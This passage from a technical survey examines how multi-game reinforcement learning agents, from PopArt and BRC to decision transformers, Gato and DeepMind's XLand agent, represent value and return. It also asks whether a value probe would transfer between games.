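which depends on the probabilities and so on the state. A task whose returns lie near 9 relies on different weight vectors from a task whose returns lie near 2. The shared output imposes one function from features to value on every task, but not one direction. A linear probe could therefore fail to carry over between two games at the last layer even though both use exactly the same output.

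### Embeddings against separate outputs

The network learns an embedding of 32 numbers for each task, along with its other parameters. In the robot tasks, both the actor and the critic receive this embedding with the robot's state. In Atari, the network combines the embedding with the image features only after the layers that process the image, so those layers apply the same computation in every game.

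Nauman and colleagues compared embeddings with separate outputs on the nine humanoid tasks, and embeddings did better at every network size. Agents with separate outputs outperformed agents trained on one task each only when the network was large enough. Their explanation is that with separate outputs, every task's value must be a linear function of the same features, whereas an embedding can change how the network computes those features.

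That explanation doesn't imply a common internal code. For a given task, the embedding adds a fixed amount to the input of each unit in the layer that receives it. If the amount is large and negative, the unit can stay inactive for the whole task. A network could therefore use one set of units for walking and another for crawling, so that the tasks have separate subspaces even though the results are added up in a shared output.

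The measurements of gradient conflict are ambiguous for a similar reason. Two tasks conflict when the update that would help one has a negative cosine with the update that would help the other. On the humanoid tasks, conflicts became rarer as the network grew. This may be because larger networks find solutions that suit several tasks, or because they have enough capacity to handle the tasks separately.

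BRC's success came mainly from its larger critic rather than its embeddings. Nauman and colleagues trained agents with every combination of the three components, again on the humanoid tasks. The larger critic accounted for 62% of the improvement, and cross-entropy and embeddings together accounted for the other 38%.

The task embeddings show which tasks the network treats as similar. In a set of 80 tasks with 12 robot bodies, a plot of the embeddings' two main directions of variation grouped tasks by body, which makes sense because the body determines how actions change the state. But the embeddings are inputs, so two tasks with similar embeddings could still have different value directions later in the network. For example, opening and closing a drawer use the same arm but have opposite goals.

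### What BRC shows in Atari and in transfer

On 26 Atari games, the multi-game agent reached a mean human-normalized score of 0.849, against 0.667 for BRC agents trained on one game each. But it scored lower than the single-game agents in more than half of the games, and Boxing alone accounts for roughly 0.145 of the 0.182 difference in means. The multi-game agent scored 45.1 in Boxing and the single-game agent scored −0.1, which is a large gap after normalization because a human scores only about 12. One network with one value output can evidently learn 26 dissimilar games about as well as 26 networks can, but the scores don't show that learning one game generally helped with another.

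The detailed transfer results come from robot control, where agents that started from the weights of a multi-task agent learned faster on 15 new tasks than agents that started from scratch. They also learned faster than new agents given the multi-task agent's recorded experience, so the weights were more useful than that data. In a smaller test with three new humanoid tasks, transfer improved with network size and the number of training tasks.

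In the most striking transfer result, Nauman and colleagues trained an agent to manipulate 85 objects with a robot hand, then froze the network and gave it 29 new objects. For each new object, they only chose which of the 85 learned embeddings to use, based on about 300 steps of experience. The success rate exceeded 90%, and even a random embedding worked reasonably well.

None of these three tests isolates the format of value. In the first two, everything the network had learned was transferred to the new task together, including how to control the body. In the third, only the object changed, while the hand and the kind of goal stayed the same, which is closer to a new level than to a new game. Success there also depended on the actor, since the critic was frozen and received no further training.

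### Designs from late 2025 and 2026

Newer agents use different designs. ScaleZero, the agent in *One Model for All Tasks* (Pu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), has a separate value output for each game. It learns a model of each game and plans by searching through imagined moves. Its features come from a shared transformer, and its value outputs, like BRC's, give probabilities over a range of values, which the paper presents as a way to handle different scales.

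Unlike PopArt, ScaleZero uses its value estimates when choosing actions, because its search relies on them to judge the positions it reaches. But the search only compares positions within one game, and nothing in training or play requires an estimate from Pong to be comparable with one from Seaquest.

In place of some ordinary layers, ScaleZero has eight specialized subnetworks, called experts, and one that processes every input. A router sends each input to one of the eight. Pu and colleagues derive an approximate limit on gradient conflict in such a layer once the routing has settled:

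conflict ≤ G · U/(ab)

Here a and b are the numbers of experts that two tasks use, U is the number they have in common, and G is the largest conflict within any one expert. If each task uses two experts, the limit is a quarter of G when the tasks share one expert and zero when they share none. The layer reduces conflict by sending tasks to different experts, which should make separate subspaces more likely. However, the expert that processes every input and the other shared layers still allow a common code.

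ScaleZero's mean score on 26 Atari games was 0.39. The mean was 0.38 for 26 single-game agents using UniZero, the older design ScaleZero builds on, and 0.31 for one UniZero agent trained on all the games. ScaleZero's median was 0.16, below the single-game agents' 0.21. In tests on eight games, Pu and colleagues also added a task embedding to UniZero, which sped up early learning in simple games but did little for the harder ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict BRC's result, because BRC used embeddings instead of separate outputs, while UniZero used both.

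An intermediate design uses several critics, but fewer than one per game. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-World Models*, trained one actor and 12 critics on 26 Atari games, and one actor and 20 critics on 50 robot-arm tasks. To choose which games share a critic, the algorithm trains a model of the games on random play during a short warm-up phase, records the gradient that each game produces and groups games with similar gradients. The agent hasn't learned to play at that point, so the groups reflect similar pictures and dynamics more than similar ways of computing value.

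Each critic assigns probabilities to 255 values on a compressed scale, symlog, which for positive numbers is the logarithm of 1 + x. A return of 15 becomes about 2.8 and a return of 2,500 about 7.8, so a ratio of 167 shrinks to less than 3. Unlike PopArt, symlog needs no running statistics, but games with high returns still have higher values on the scale than games with low returns.

The agent's mean score was 110.4%, close to the 114.2% of 26 separate agents of a comparable design, and it used half the storage. Random groups of games did worse than groups based on gradients. But the groups also determine which games share an image encoder and several prediction outputs, so the critics may not be responsible for the difference.

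Zhang and colleagues also train the network to identify the game from its internal state through a single linear layer, and performance dropped when they removed this requirement. Because of this training, the state passed to the actor and critics contains the game's identity in a form that a linear probe can pick up. A value probe fitted to pooled frames from several games could therefore score well by using only the game's identity.

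The actor in this design would be a good place to look for a value direction that didn't come from training a value output. It is a separate network used for all 26 games, and the critics' losses don't train it or the internal state it reads. That state does have to support reward predictions, though, so the actor would receive some value-related information from the start.

*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, June 2026) returns to critics shared across all tasks. Its agent, MR.Q, has two critics that estimate the same quantity, and the second is there to curb overestimation. The actor and critics take the same learned features as input, along with an embedding of a written instruction, such as a description of the task. The encoder that produces these features learns by predicting the next features, the reward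 and whether the episode will end.

The largest experiment covered 200 tasks, mostly robot control but also arcade-style games and a version of Atari with continuous actions. MR.Q learned faster than Newt, an agent that plans with a learned model, but the two ended with about the same performance. After further training on each of 28 new tasks, MR.Q scored 0.62 on average and Newt 0.55. Both agents had already trained on many tasks, so this comparison doesn't show how much either gained from that earlier training.

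Obando-Ceron and colleagues also examined the geometry of the features in two sets of robot tasks. The tasks formed well-separated clusters when plotted along the two main directions of variation. Describing 95% of the variation took 89 directions in one set and 66 in the other, compared with 21 and 15 for an agent without the encoder. The tasks could form separate clusters whether value increases in the same direction within each cluster or in unrelated directions.

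### A common scale is not a common code

The designs differ in how much they require of the critic's last layer:

| Agent | Value output | Common format at the output |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | One linear output for all games | Imposed: one direction |
| IMPALA with PopArt | One linear output per game | Permitted |
| BRC | One set of probabilities for all tasks | Imposed: one function, but not one direction |
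| ScaleZero | One set of probabilities per game | Permitted |
| Mixture-of-World Models | 12 critics for 26 Atari games | Imposed within a group, avoided between groups |
| MR.Q | Two critics, each serving all tasks | Imposed: one function |

Agents with one value output and agents with many have both learned large sets of tasks, so neither design is necessary. It is hard to tell which works better by comparing scores across papers. PopArt's agent trained on more than 11 billion frames, while the later Atari agents had about 100,000 steps per game, and differences between the underlying algorithms probably affect scores more than the choice of value output does.

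The evidence on scale is firmer. Multi-task critics learn badly when a few tasks dominate the updates, and several very different remedies work. With the network and its separate outputs unchanged, adding PopArt's normalization raised the median score on raw rewards from near zero to 107%. BRC's comparison of losses supports the same conclusion in robot control.

But normalization changes the targets, and many different internal representations can produce the same targets. In the earlier example with three features, the true values under rescaled readouts are 15, 25, 35 and 45, while the probe predicts 1, 2, 3 and 4. Normalizing either set gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the readouts become identical. If value in game B depends on y or z instead, normalizing its returns doesn't change the direction that represents value, and the probe from game A still fails.

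The common scale also means different things in different agents. In PopArt, zero stands for an average return in that game, so the row's targets no longer reflect the typical difference between games. In BRC, 10 stands for the best return so far. A game whose returns range from 90 to 110 therefore uses only the range from about 8.2 to 10, while a game with one rare success may stay near zero most of the time. BRC's critic could therefore still benefit from encoding which game it is in as part of its value estimate, even though every return fits the same range.

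## How agents trained on recorded play represent return

Some agents learn many games offline, meaning they train on a fixed archive of what earlier players saw, did and scored instead of playing the games themselves. Offline agents vary more in how they handle return than agents that learn by playing do. Some predict it in one vocabulary for all games, some estimate it separately for each game, and those trained only to imitate have no output for it.

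### Return as a token

In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one transformer on recordings of DQN agents playing 41 Atari games. These agents were developed from the action-value agent that Mnih and colleagues described in 2013. The recordings cover two complete training runs per game, about 4.1 billion steps in all, so they include both clumsy early play and skilled late play.

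The transformer predicts the next token in a sequence, much as a language model does with text. For each frame, the sequence contains 36 patches of the picture, then the return, the action and the reward. Each reward is clipped to −1, 0 or 1. The return is the undiscounted sum of future clipped rewards, rounded to a whole number from −20 to 100. All games use the same 121 return tokens.

This prediction is a set of probabilities for what happened next in the recordings, where the player might have been a beginner or an expert. It resembles a critic's estimate, but it isn't the value of the agent's own policy. An agent that copied the recordings would play at the level of this mixture of players, so the agent has to aim for the better play among them.

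### Tilting the prediction towards high returns

At each frame, the agent first computes the probability P(R) of every return token. It then adds a bonus that grows with the return:

log P(R | expert) = log P(R) + κ (R − R_low)/(R_high − R_low) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lee and colleagues set κ = 10, R_low = −20 and R_high = 100 for every game, so each extra point of return multiplies a token's odds by e^(10/120), or about 1.09. The agent drops the lowest-scoring tokens, draws a return from the tilted probabilities, and then draws an action from the model's predictions for play that achieves that return. Google Research's *Training Generalist Agents with Multi-Game Decision Transformers* calls this asking for optimality.

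Suppose the model considers three returns possible:

| Return | Model's probability | Tilt relative to a return of 10 | Probability after the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 2.30 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 12.18 | 0.46 |

The average target rises from 17 to about 27. A return of 40, the least likely outcome in the recordings, is now the most likely target.

The agent scored 126% of human level by the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the games. The recordings scored 101%. A version of the model without return tokens, which only imitated the recordings, did worse in 31 of the 41 games. Agents trained on a single game still did best.

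In this design, return is therefore part of the input the agent uses to choose an action. Experiments with single-task agents give direct evidence that it affects the choice. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) varied the requested return and measured the return the agent achieved. The two were highly correlated on every task, and nearly equal in Pong. But a requested return is an instruction, which an agent can follow without judging how well the game is going.

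### A common vocabulary without a common code

The return token "40" is the same output in every game, so the last layer has to produce it through the same weights each time. As with BRC's critic in the previous section, this imposes one function on all games but not one value direction. Training treats the tokens as separate categories, so predicting 41 when the answer is 40 is no better than predicting 90, and the loss doesn't require the network to arrange the tokens in order along a line.

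Earlier layers are constrained even less. The model could predict "40" from the bricks left in Breakout and from the number of enemies in another game, using features that have nothing in common until the last layers. Lee and colleagues found that the model consistently attends to the player's character, other objects and the space the player can move into, but they did not examine how its layers encode return.

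Testing whether a probe for return carries over between games would require choosing its position in the sequence carefully. Once the return token has entered the sequence, the activations contain the requested return as an input, encoded as a vector that is the same in every game. A probe there could carry over just by recovering that input. The position just before the return token is better, but earlier frames cause a similar problem. The model receives four frames at once, with their returns and rewards, so after the first frame it can get close to the correct return by subtracting the latest reward from the previous return. Only the first frame requires it to estimate the return from the image.

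The tests on new games don't settle the matter either. Lee and colleagues held out five games (Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner) and fine-tuned the model on 1% of the recordings of each. It outperformed every other pretrained model they compared, including several that had learned only to represent the pictures. But fine-tuning retrained the return predictions along with everything else. A more informative test would run the model on Pong before fine-tuning and compare its predictions with the returns that follow.

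### Scaled Q-learning: a separate output for each game

*Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) describes a single network trained on 40 of the same games, with a separate linear output layer for each game. The method, Scaled Q-learning, estimates the action value of every available move and has no separate actor. It learns by bootstrapping, as a critic does, so it can combine the good parts of several mediocre recordings. Offline training gives the agent no chance to try an overrated action and discover that it is bad, so an extra penalty deliberately keeps the estimates slightly low by reducing them for actions that the recordings don't contain.

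Two other choices affect the geometry. The first is a categorical output like BRC's. With the largest network in the comparison, replacing squared error with a categorical output raised the median score from 59.5% to 98.9%, even though the squared-error version already corrected for reward scale. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the gain comes from reducing interference between games with different value ranges, which PopArt and BRC also address. As with BRC, a game with a categorical output has no single value direction to compare with another game's.

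The second is feature normalization, which rescales the feature vector to length 1. In a test on six games, it raised the same network's median score from 80.4% to 98.0%. Without normalization, a network could represent a high return in every game by making all of its active features larger, whichever features those were. Normalized features can represent value only through their direction, so the network can't use length as a common signal across games, though it could still use a common direction.

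Kumar and colleagues compared their agent with the decision transformer on two sets of recordings, again using interquartile means:

| Recordings | Score of the recordings | Scaled Q-learning | Decision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20% of DQN's training | 51% | 77.8% | 30.6% |
| All of DQN's training | 93.5% | 114.1% | 111.8% |

The large gap in the first row is probably due to the learning method. A model that predicts what recorded players did has few good examples to learn from when none of them played well, whatever form its return predictions take. With good recordings, the agent with 40 separate outputs and the agent with one vocabulary score almost the same. The networks also differ in architecture and size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the output format.

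To test transfer, Kumar and colleagues used the same five held-out games and the same 1% of recordings. Pretraining on the 40 games improved the score by 45% over training the same network from scratch, and the agent outperformed the other pretrained methods by 82% on average. But they kept only the layers that process the picture and gave the later layers new random weights, so the agent had to relearn how to turn features into value. The improvement is therefore evidence that visual features carry over to new games, but not that a format for value does.

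Some of what carried over may still be related to reward. In a separate test on altered versions of Breakout, Hero and Freeway, features from Scaled Q-learning worked much better than features from a network trained to fill in missing parts of Atari pictures. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to small changes on the screen that matter for play, which a network trained on pictures alone may fail to capture. When they trained on a new game, Space Invaders, by playing it instead of using recordings, none of the pretrained features helped much.

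### Why each game needed its own target

The decision transformer's return tokens use the same units in every game, but the same return can mean different levels of success. At the start of a game, a return of 30 is about what a human achieves in Freeway and more than twice what a human achieves in Boxing. The tilt doesn't adjust for this difference. If all three returns in the earlier example were ten times smaller (1, 2 and 4), the same formula would raise the average target only from 1.7 to 1.77, so it would barely steer the agent towards good play.

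In other games the tilt is too strong. It favors a return of 100 over a return of 10 by a factor of e^7.5, or about 1,800. If the model assigns a probability of 0.001 to a return of 100 and 0.5 to a return of 10, the tilt makes 100 more than three times as likely as 10 to be the target, unless the cutoff removes it. A target of 100 is reasonable only if someone has scored 100 in that game.

Tatematsu and Wachi (2025) found this problem in the published model in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*. In two games they plotted, the tilted probabilities allowed targets between 60 and 100, although no recorded episode had reached such a return. The model then had to choose actions for a target that was absent from its training data for that game. Their method changes how the agent picks its target without changing the network's weights.

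The first of its two corrections replaces the exponential bonus with a share calculated from each game's recordings. Tatematsu and Wachi label the last 10% of a DQN agent's episodes as expert play and compute, for each return, the share of episodes with that return that are labeled expert. In Time Pilot, this share rises with the return, roughly as the original formula assumes, but its maximum is much lower. In Amidar, it looks more like a bell curve.

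The second correction gives the model's predictions less weight the more they differ from the recorded returns. The method averages the predicted probabilities over the first 20 steps of play and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, to measure how far this average is from the distribution of returns in the recordings. After that, it gives the model's log-probabilities a weight of 1/(D + 1) and the recorded frequencies the rest. If D is 0, the agent uses only the model's predictions, and if D is 1, it weights both equally. The predictions were too low in Breakout and quite different from the recordings in Amidar.

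Across 39 games, the interquartile mean score rose from 1.35 to 1.73 times human level, a gain of 28% without further training. Most of the gain came from the correction based on counts from the recordings, which alone raised the mean to 1.61, while the other correction alone raised it to 1.37. Scores improved by more than 10% in 14 games and fell by more than 10% in four, including Frostbite, where the score dropped from 0.50 to 0.19. The method is approximate because it applies statistics about whole episodes to the return remaining partway through an episode.

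So the same token can stand for an ordinary result in one game, an excellent one in another and an impossible one in a third, and in some games the model's predicted probabilities are also badly off. This is evidence against a common scale of success at the output. It is weaker evidence about how the model represents success internally, because a model that used one value direction for every game but rescaled the readout for each would have the same problems.

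*Elastic Decision Transformer* (Wu, Wang and Hamaya, 2023) kept the common tilt but added another estimate of return. Its agent, trained on 20 Atari games, also predicts the best return that appears achievable from the current position, based on the recordings. The loss for this prediction penalizes an estimate 99 times as heavily for being too low as for being too high by the same amount. The agent computes the estimate for several lengths of history and uses the length that gives the highest one, which lets it disregard a poor start. It only compares estimates for the same moment of the same game, so they don't need a common scale across games. A network can therefore carry more than one quantity related to success, and a probe for return might pick up the typical outcome, the best achievable outcome or some combination of the two.

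### Agents trained only to imitate

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) left return out of training. Their agent, Gato, is a single transformer that plays Atari games, controls robots and produces text. It learns to predict the actions and text in its training data, but not rewards or returns. It reached human level or better on 23 Atari games. Training on other tasks did not help it learn Boxing, which the researchers had held out.

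Training an agent to imitate recorded play does not guarantee that it learns to estimate value. It might still do so if this helps it predict the next action, since players who are losing often act differently from players who are winning. If the recordings come from players of mixed ability, the agent may also learn to recognize skill, because this helps it predict each player's moves. Skilled players also collect higher returns, so a probe could predict return from the player's skill alone, without any information about the current position.

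Gato's data reduces that problem but worsens another. Reed and colleagues kept only episodes that reached at least 80% of expert return, so most of the remaining variation in future return probably comes from how much of the episode is left. A probe that tracked elapsed time would therefore score well on this data. A plot of Gato's internal representations shows that they cluster by task, but, as with MR.Q, this doesn't settle whether the tasks share a value direction.

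Later game-playing agents mostly follow the same approach. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024) drops the requested return and uses plain imitation for Atari, robot control and questions about images. In *Pixels to Play*, Yue, Green and colleagues (2025) trained an agent for 3D games on labeled human play and on public videos, using a second model to infer the players' actions in the videos. In *Game-TARS*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) pretrained an agent on more than 500 billion tokens of recorded play and other data. The agent acts through keyboard and mouse and occasionally writes out its reasoning, which makes it similar to agents built on language models.

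The agent in *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) covers more games than any of the others. The researchers collected 40,000 hours of public video from more than 1,000 games, using videos that show the player's controller inputs on screen, and trained a separate network to read those inputs. The agent takes a single frame and produces the next 16 actions. Its training data contains no rewards.

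To test transfer, Magne and colleagues left one game out of pretraining, then fine-tuned the agent on a limited amount of play from that game and compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same data. With 30 hours of data from a 3D role-playing game, pretraining improved success by 52% in combat and 25% in navigation, but only by 5% in tasks built on that game's own mechanics. The agent seems to have learned ways of moving and fighting that carry over between games, but these results don't show whether it also learned a shared representation of how well a fight is going.

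No one appears to have published a value probe of Gato or any of these later agents. NitroGen would be a good candidate, because its weights are public and no part of it has been trained on reward. Its benchmark has 30 tasks with defined goals across 10 games, so researchers could train a probe on some of the games to predict whether an attempt will succeed, then test it on the others. NitroGen processes each frame with SigLIP 2, an image encoder that had already learned to match pictures with text. A probe might be able to read a health bar from that encoder's features before any training on games, so the control should use the original encoder instead of a network with random weights.

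Lee and colleagues also trained an imitation model, which allows a cleaner comparison. It has the same architecture as their decision transformer and learned from the same recordings, but without return tokens. If a probe fitted on some games predicted return on other games equally well in both models, the shared format would not be a result of training on a common return vocabulary.

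## What inspection of multi-game agents has found

Most multi-game designs don't determine how the inner layers represent value, so finding out requires looking inside trained agents. The most direct test would be to fit a value probe on some of the games that one actor-critic agent plays and try it on the others. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this. Among recent studies of value, *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) inspects a critic trained on a single game, and *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) probes robot-control models.

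Researchers who looked inside networks trained on many games mostly asked other questions, such as whether activations group by game or which weights the network uses for each task. DeepMind came closest to the direct test when it analyzed its XLand agent, because it looked for signs of success in activations pooled from many games.

### Ten Atari games in one network

In *Policy Distillation*, an early look inside a multi-game network, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) trained ten DQN agents, each on a different Atari game, then trained a single "student" network to copy how all ten chose their actions. The student used most of its layers for every game but had a small separate output block for each. On average, it reached 89.3% of the original agents' scores. A single DQN agent trained directly on all ten games did no better than chance in most of them.

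The student has no critic, and its training targets omit most of what a critic would learn. Rusu and colleagues computed each target by dividing the teacher's action values by 0.01 and applying a softmax, which gives a set of action probabilities. A softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs, so the targets, like advantages, show which action is better and by how much, but not whether the state is good. This makes the student interesting to probe for value.

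Rusu and colleagues mapped the student network's activations with t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions and tries to keep neighboring points close together. Points from the same game grouped together in the first layer, which may only mean that the games look different. They still grouped by game in the last shared layer, though activations varied more within each game. The researchers thought this variation probably reflected the student's outputs.

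As with the clusters in MR.Q and Gato, separate groups don't rule out a common value direction. Suppose one feature is 0 in every frame of Pong and 100 in every frame of Seaquest, while a second feature equals value and runs from 1 to 4 in both games. A t-SNE map would show two groups because every Pong frame is far from every Seaquest frame, even though value increases in the same direction in both games. The map could look the same if value in Seaquest depended on a third feature instead. The map does show that the last shared layer still contains the identity of the game, which a value probe fitted to pooled frames could use.

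### Which parts of a network the tasks share

*Language Expansion In Text-Based Games* (Ansari, Sagar and colleagues, 2018) applied the same copying method to small text worlds. Each world has four rooms, and the player completes a quest by finding the right room and typing a command such as "eat pizza". One student learned to complete every quest in three worlds, one of which had a different layout from the other two.

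Ansari and colleagues examined how the student handled different worlds by measuring how strongly each output of a layer responds to a small change in each input. They averaged these responses over 100 states per world and compared two worlds with different layouts on a scale from 0 to 255. In the smaller of two networks, the average difference was about 24 in a shared layer, 138 in the layers that score actions and 124 in those that score objects. They conclude that the early part of the network learns something general and the later part learns what is specific to each game.

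Much of this pattern follows from the design. Each world has its own output layers, whose weights would probably differ even if the same computation worked in both worlds. The shared layer uses the same weights in both worlds, so its responses can differ only if different units are active. The small difference in that layer suggests that the two worlds use roughly the same units, which is some evidence against separate subspaces. But the worlds have the same quests and commands, and the measurement doesn't show how the shared units represent value.

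*Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (Liu, Laux and colleagues, 2026) examines the weights of a network that estimates action values. Each task is to find a different target, and a set of inputs identifies the current task. The researchers froze the network, then looked for a smaller set of weights for each task that would give nearly the same action values as the full network. This makes the study more relevant to value than one that looks for weights that preserve only the agent's choices.

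In a simple grid world with targets of four colors, about 97% of the weights left after pruning were used for every task. Only 1.6% were specific to a task, and most of those connected the task inputs to the first hidden layer. The results were similar in an underwater simulator with crabs, shells and octopuses as targets, but the full network there had learned a rather poor policy that performed about equally well on every task, so the grid world is better evidence.

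These results show that a network can use almost the same weights to estimate value in several tasks. But finding a red object and finding a blue one are much more similar tasks than Pong and Seaquest. A weight counts as shared even if it carries different information in different tasks. The task inputs can change which units are active, so a few task-specific weights at the start of the network could have large effects later in it.

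*Attentive Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that shared less of its network between tasks when they conflicted. The agent has several subnetworks and learns how much to use each one for each task. In one experiment, two sets of grid-world tasks looked identical but had opposite rewards. Given three subnetworks, the agent tended to use a different one for each set and left the third almost unused. In another experiment, one subnetwork specialized in a connect-four task, but the agent also used part of it for the grid-world tasks.

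Opposite rewards favor separating the tasks within the network, since the same picture can be promising in one task and bad in the other. But this separation doesn't show that the network represents value in a different format for each task. Each subnetwork could process objects according to its own tasks and then produce the same signal for expected success.

### XLand: one agent and a vast range of goals

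Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained an agent on about 700,000 games in XLand, a simulated 3D world with movable objects and up to three players. A goal in XLand is a logical formula built from simple relations, such as being near, holding or seeing something. For example, the goal "hold the purple sphere while near the yellow sphere, or see the opponent" has two options, and satisfying either one is enough.

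The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step on which its goal is satisfied and 0 otherwise. In every game, value is therefore the expected discounted number of steps on which the goal will be satisfied. The games also share their physics and controls. The best possible return still varies widely between tasks, but a common format should be easier for a network to develop here than in Atari.

The agent's network first processes the image, along with a signal about any object the agent is holding, and passes the result to a recurrent layer. This layer summarizes what has happened so far without any information about the goal. An output called the predicate predictor uses this summary to estimate which of the relations in the goal currently hold. The network also receives the goal as an input and converts it into a vector.

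A module called GOAT, short for "goal attention", combines all this information. It computes one set of features for the whole goal and another for each option, as if that option were the entire goal. A value head estimates a value from each set, using the same weights every time. If an option has a higher estimated value than the whole goal, the module switches to that option's features. The agent then uses the selected features to choose its action.

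Every goal uses the same value head, so a single function maps GOAT's features to value. Unlike the agents described earlier, this design also compares value estimates for different goals. Each option could be a game of its own, so switching between options helps only if their estimates are on a comparable scale. Replacing GOAT with a simpler design reduced performance by about 30%, although this removed the whole module and not just the comparison.

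In one test, the agent could meet its goal by putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere, among other options. At first it couldn't see the sphere, and its value estimate for the whole goal was closest to its estimate for the floor option. When the sphere came into view about 2.5 seconds into the episode, the estimate for the sphere option rose sharply, the estimate for the whole goal followed, and the agent took the pyramid to the sphere. In this agent, unlike in most actor-critics, value estimates help determine the features used to choose actions.

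### Value consistency

An agent whose goal offers several options should do at least as well as an agent with only one of them, because it can ignore the rest. If optimal play is worth 300 for option 1 and 500 for option 2, it must be worth at least 500 for the whole goal. Stooke and colleagues called this property value consistency and proved it for optimal play. They then tested whether the trained agent's own estimates were consistent in this way, using goals with two or three options. The estimate for the whole goal was at least as high as the highest estimate for any single option about 90% of the time.

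This is well above chance. If the estimates were unrelated random numbers from the same range, the whole goal would have the highest estimate only a third of the time with two options and a quarter of the time with three. But the training included extra losses that pushed the estimate for the whole goal towards that of whichever option looked best, so the result mainly shows that this training worked.

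Consistency is also a weak condition. A network that added a large constant to its estimate for every whole goal would always satisfy it, even if its estimates for the options were poor. Each comparison involves one goal and its own options at a single moment, so the 90% figure doesn't show whether an estimate of 200 means the same in one game as in another.

### Does the agent represent that it is succeeding?

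DeepMind researchers had already examined an agent that played only one type of game, Capture the Flag. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) reports probes for 200 yes-or-no features of the game's past, present and future. The agent's activity clustered according to who had the flag, where the agent was and whether it was waiting to return to play.

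Stooke and colleagues recorded 30,000 episodes of the XLand agent playing test games it had not seen in training. They summarized the activations of each of three parts of the agent's network with a Kohonen network, a grid of points fitted to the data. During fitting, the grid point closest to each recorded activation moves slightly toward it, along with that point's neighbors. As a result, nearby points on the finished grid represent similar activations. The fitting uses no information about reward or success.

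The researchers then labeled each grid point with how often a given property was true of the activations closest to it. They scored the labels' predictions by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of true cases and the share of false cases predicted correctly. Guessing scores 0.5, and they counted a property as represented if its labels scored at least 0.8.

Being in a rewarding state, where the goal is currently satisfied, met this standard. Single points on the grid also responded to rewarding states and to high value estimates, with balanced accuracy above 75% for each. Because the same grid covered all the test games, this is the closest published result to a common signal of success across games.

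The agent doesn't receive its reward as an input when choosing actions, so it has to work out from the image and the goal whether it is succeeding. The predicate predictor, which was trained on correct answers about which relations held, supplies most of the information it needs. GOAT receives the predictor's output along with the goal and only has to combine them, because the reward is a simple logical function of the two. In the earlier example, the predictor might indicate that the agent is holding the purple sphere, is near the yellow sphere and can't see the opponent. The first option is then satisfied, so the reward is 1.

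GOAT also had a second value head, used only in training, that received the previous step's reward. An extra loss pushed the two heads' estimates closer together. High value estimates can be identified in GOAT's features, which is unsurprising because the main value head computes its estimates from those features. A test against actual returns would be more informative.

The published scores also pool the games, so a method could score well by identifying the game rather than detecting success. Suppose half of the frames come from an easy game where the agent is in a rewarding state 90% of the time, and half from a hard game where it is in a rewarding state 10% of the time. A method that only tells the two games apart would then have a balanced accuracy of 90%.

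Game identity probably doesn't explain the whole result. The number of options in a goal could be identified from the part of the network that encodes the goal, but not from GOAT's output, so at least some information about the type of game seems to be lost before the network produces actions and values. The activity on the grid also changes during an episode, even though the game stays the same.

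A second test episode gives a suggestive example. The agent had to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor, but the world had no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed partly on the upper floor, then froze it in place and used it as a ramp. Its value estimate rose quickly once it could see the pyramid at the top of the ramp, before it reached its goal. Later, the activity on the grid closely resembled that at the end of the episode with the black pyramid and yellow sphere. Stooke and colleagues interpret this pattern as a "content" state.

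A shared format would produce this kind of similarity between games with different goals. But the evidence is two selected episodes, and the similarity could reflect current reward more than expected success. Current reward and expected success are hard to separate in XLand because an agent that has satisfied its goal can often keep collecting reward by staying where it is. Frames in which the agent is close to succeeding but has not yet done so would separate them better.

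XLand's agent is told its goal, so even a clear result within each game might not apply to agents that aren't. It can compare the scene with a description of success, using the same module in every game. An Atari agent has to learn what counts as success in each game from the screen and past rewards, so it is less likely to develop a common signal.

### Several value estimates within one game

Research on CoinRun, a Procgen platform game, suggests that a critic may need more than one way of computing value even within a single game. In *Sparse Attention Guided Dynamic Value Estimation for Single-Task Multi-Scene Reinforcement Learning*, Singh and Zheng (2021) kept one policy fixed, tuned a separate critic for each of 50 CoinRun levels, and compared the values these critics gave to the same picture. The values formed several clusters, which an ordinary critic with a recurrent layer did not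 reproduce. Some of the spread may be error, though, because many of the critics had probably never seen that exact picture in training.

Their own critic computes several candidate values for each state and takes their weighted average. For example, candidates of 9, 6 and 2 with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give a final estimate of 6.3 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 7.7. The weights depend on what has happened so far in the episode, which may give clues about the level. An additional loss pushes the critic to rely mostly on one candidate at a time, while using all of them over the course of play.

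To find out what each candidate responded to, the researchers collected the states in which it was active, mapped them with t-SNE and inspected the groups by hand. With three candidates, the division looked like this:

| Candidate | Typical situations in CoinRun |
|---|---|
| First | Double jumps from one side to the other; crossing moving enemies |
| Second | Landing after a jump from higher ground; high jumps with little view of what comes next |
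| Third | Precise climbs; jumps over wide valleys |

The candidates therefore divided the game by type of obstacle, which can appear in many levels. But the additional loss required some division, and people had to use their judgment to choose these descriptions. The result shows that such a division can work, but it doesn't show that an ordinary critic would develop one.

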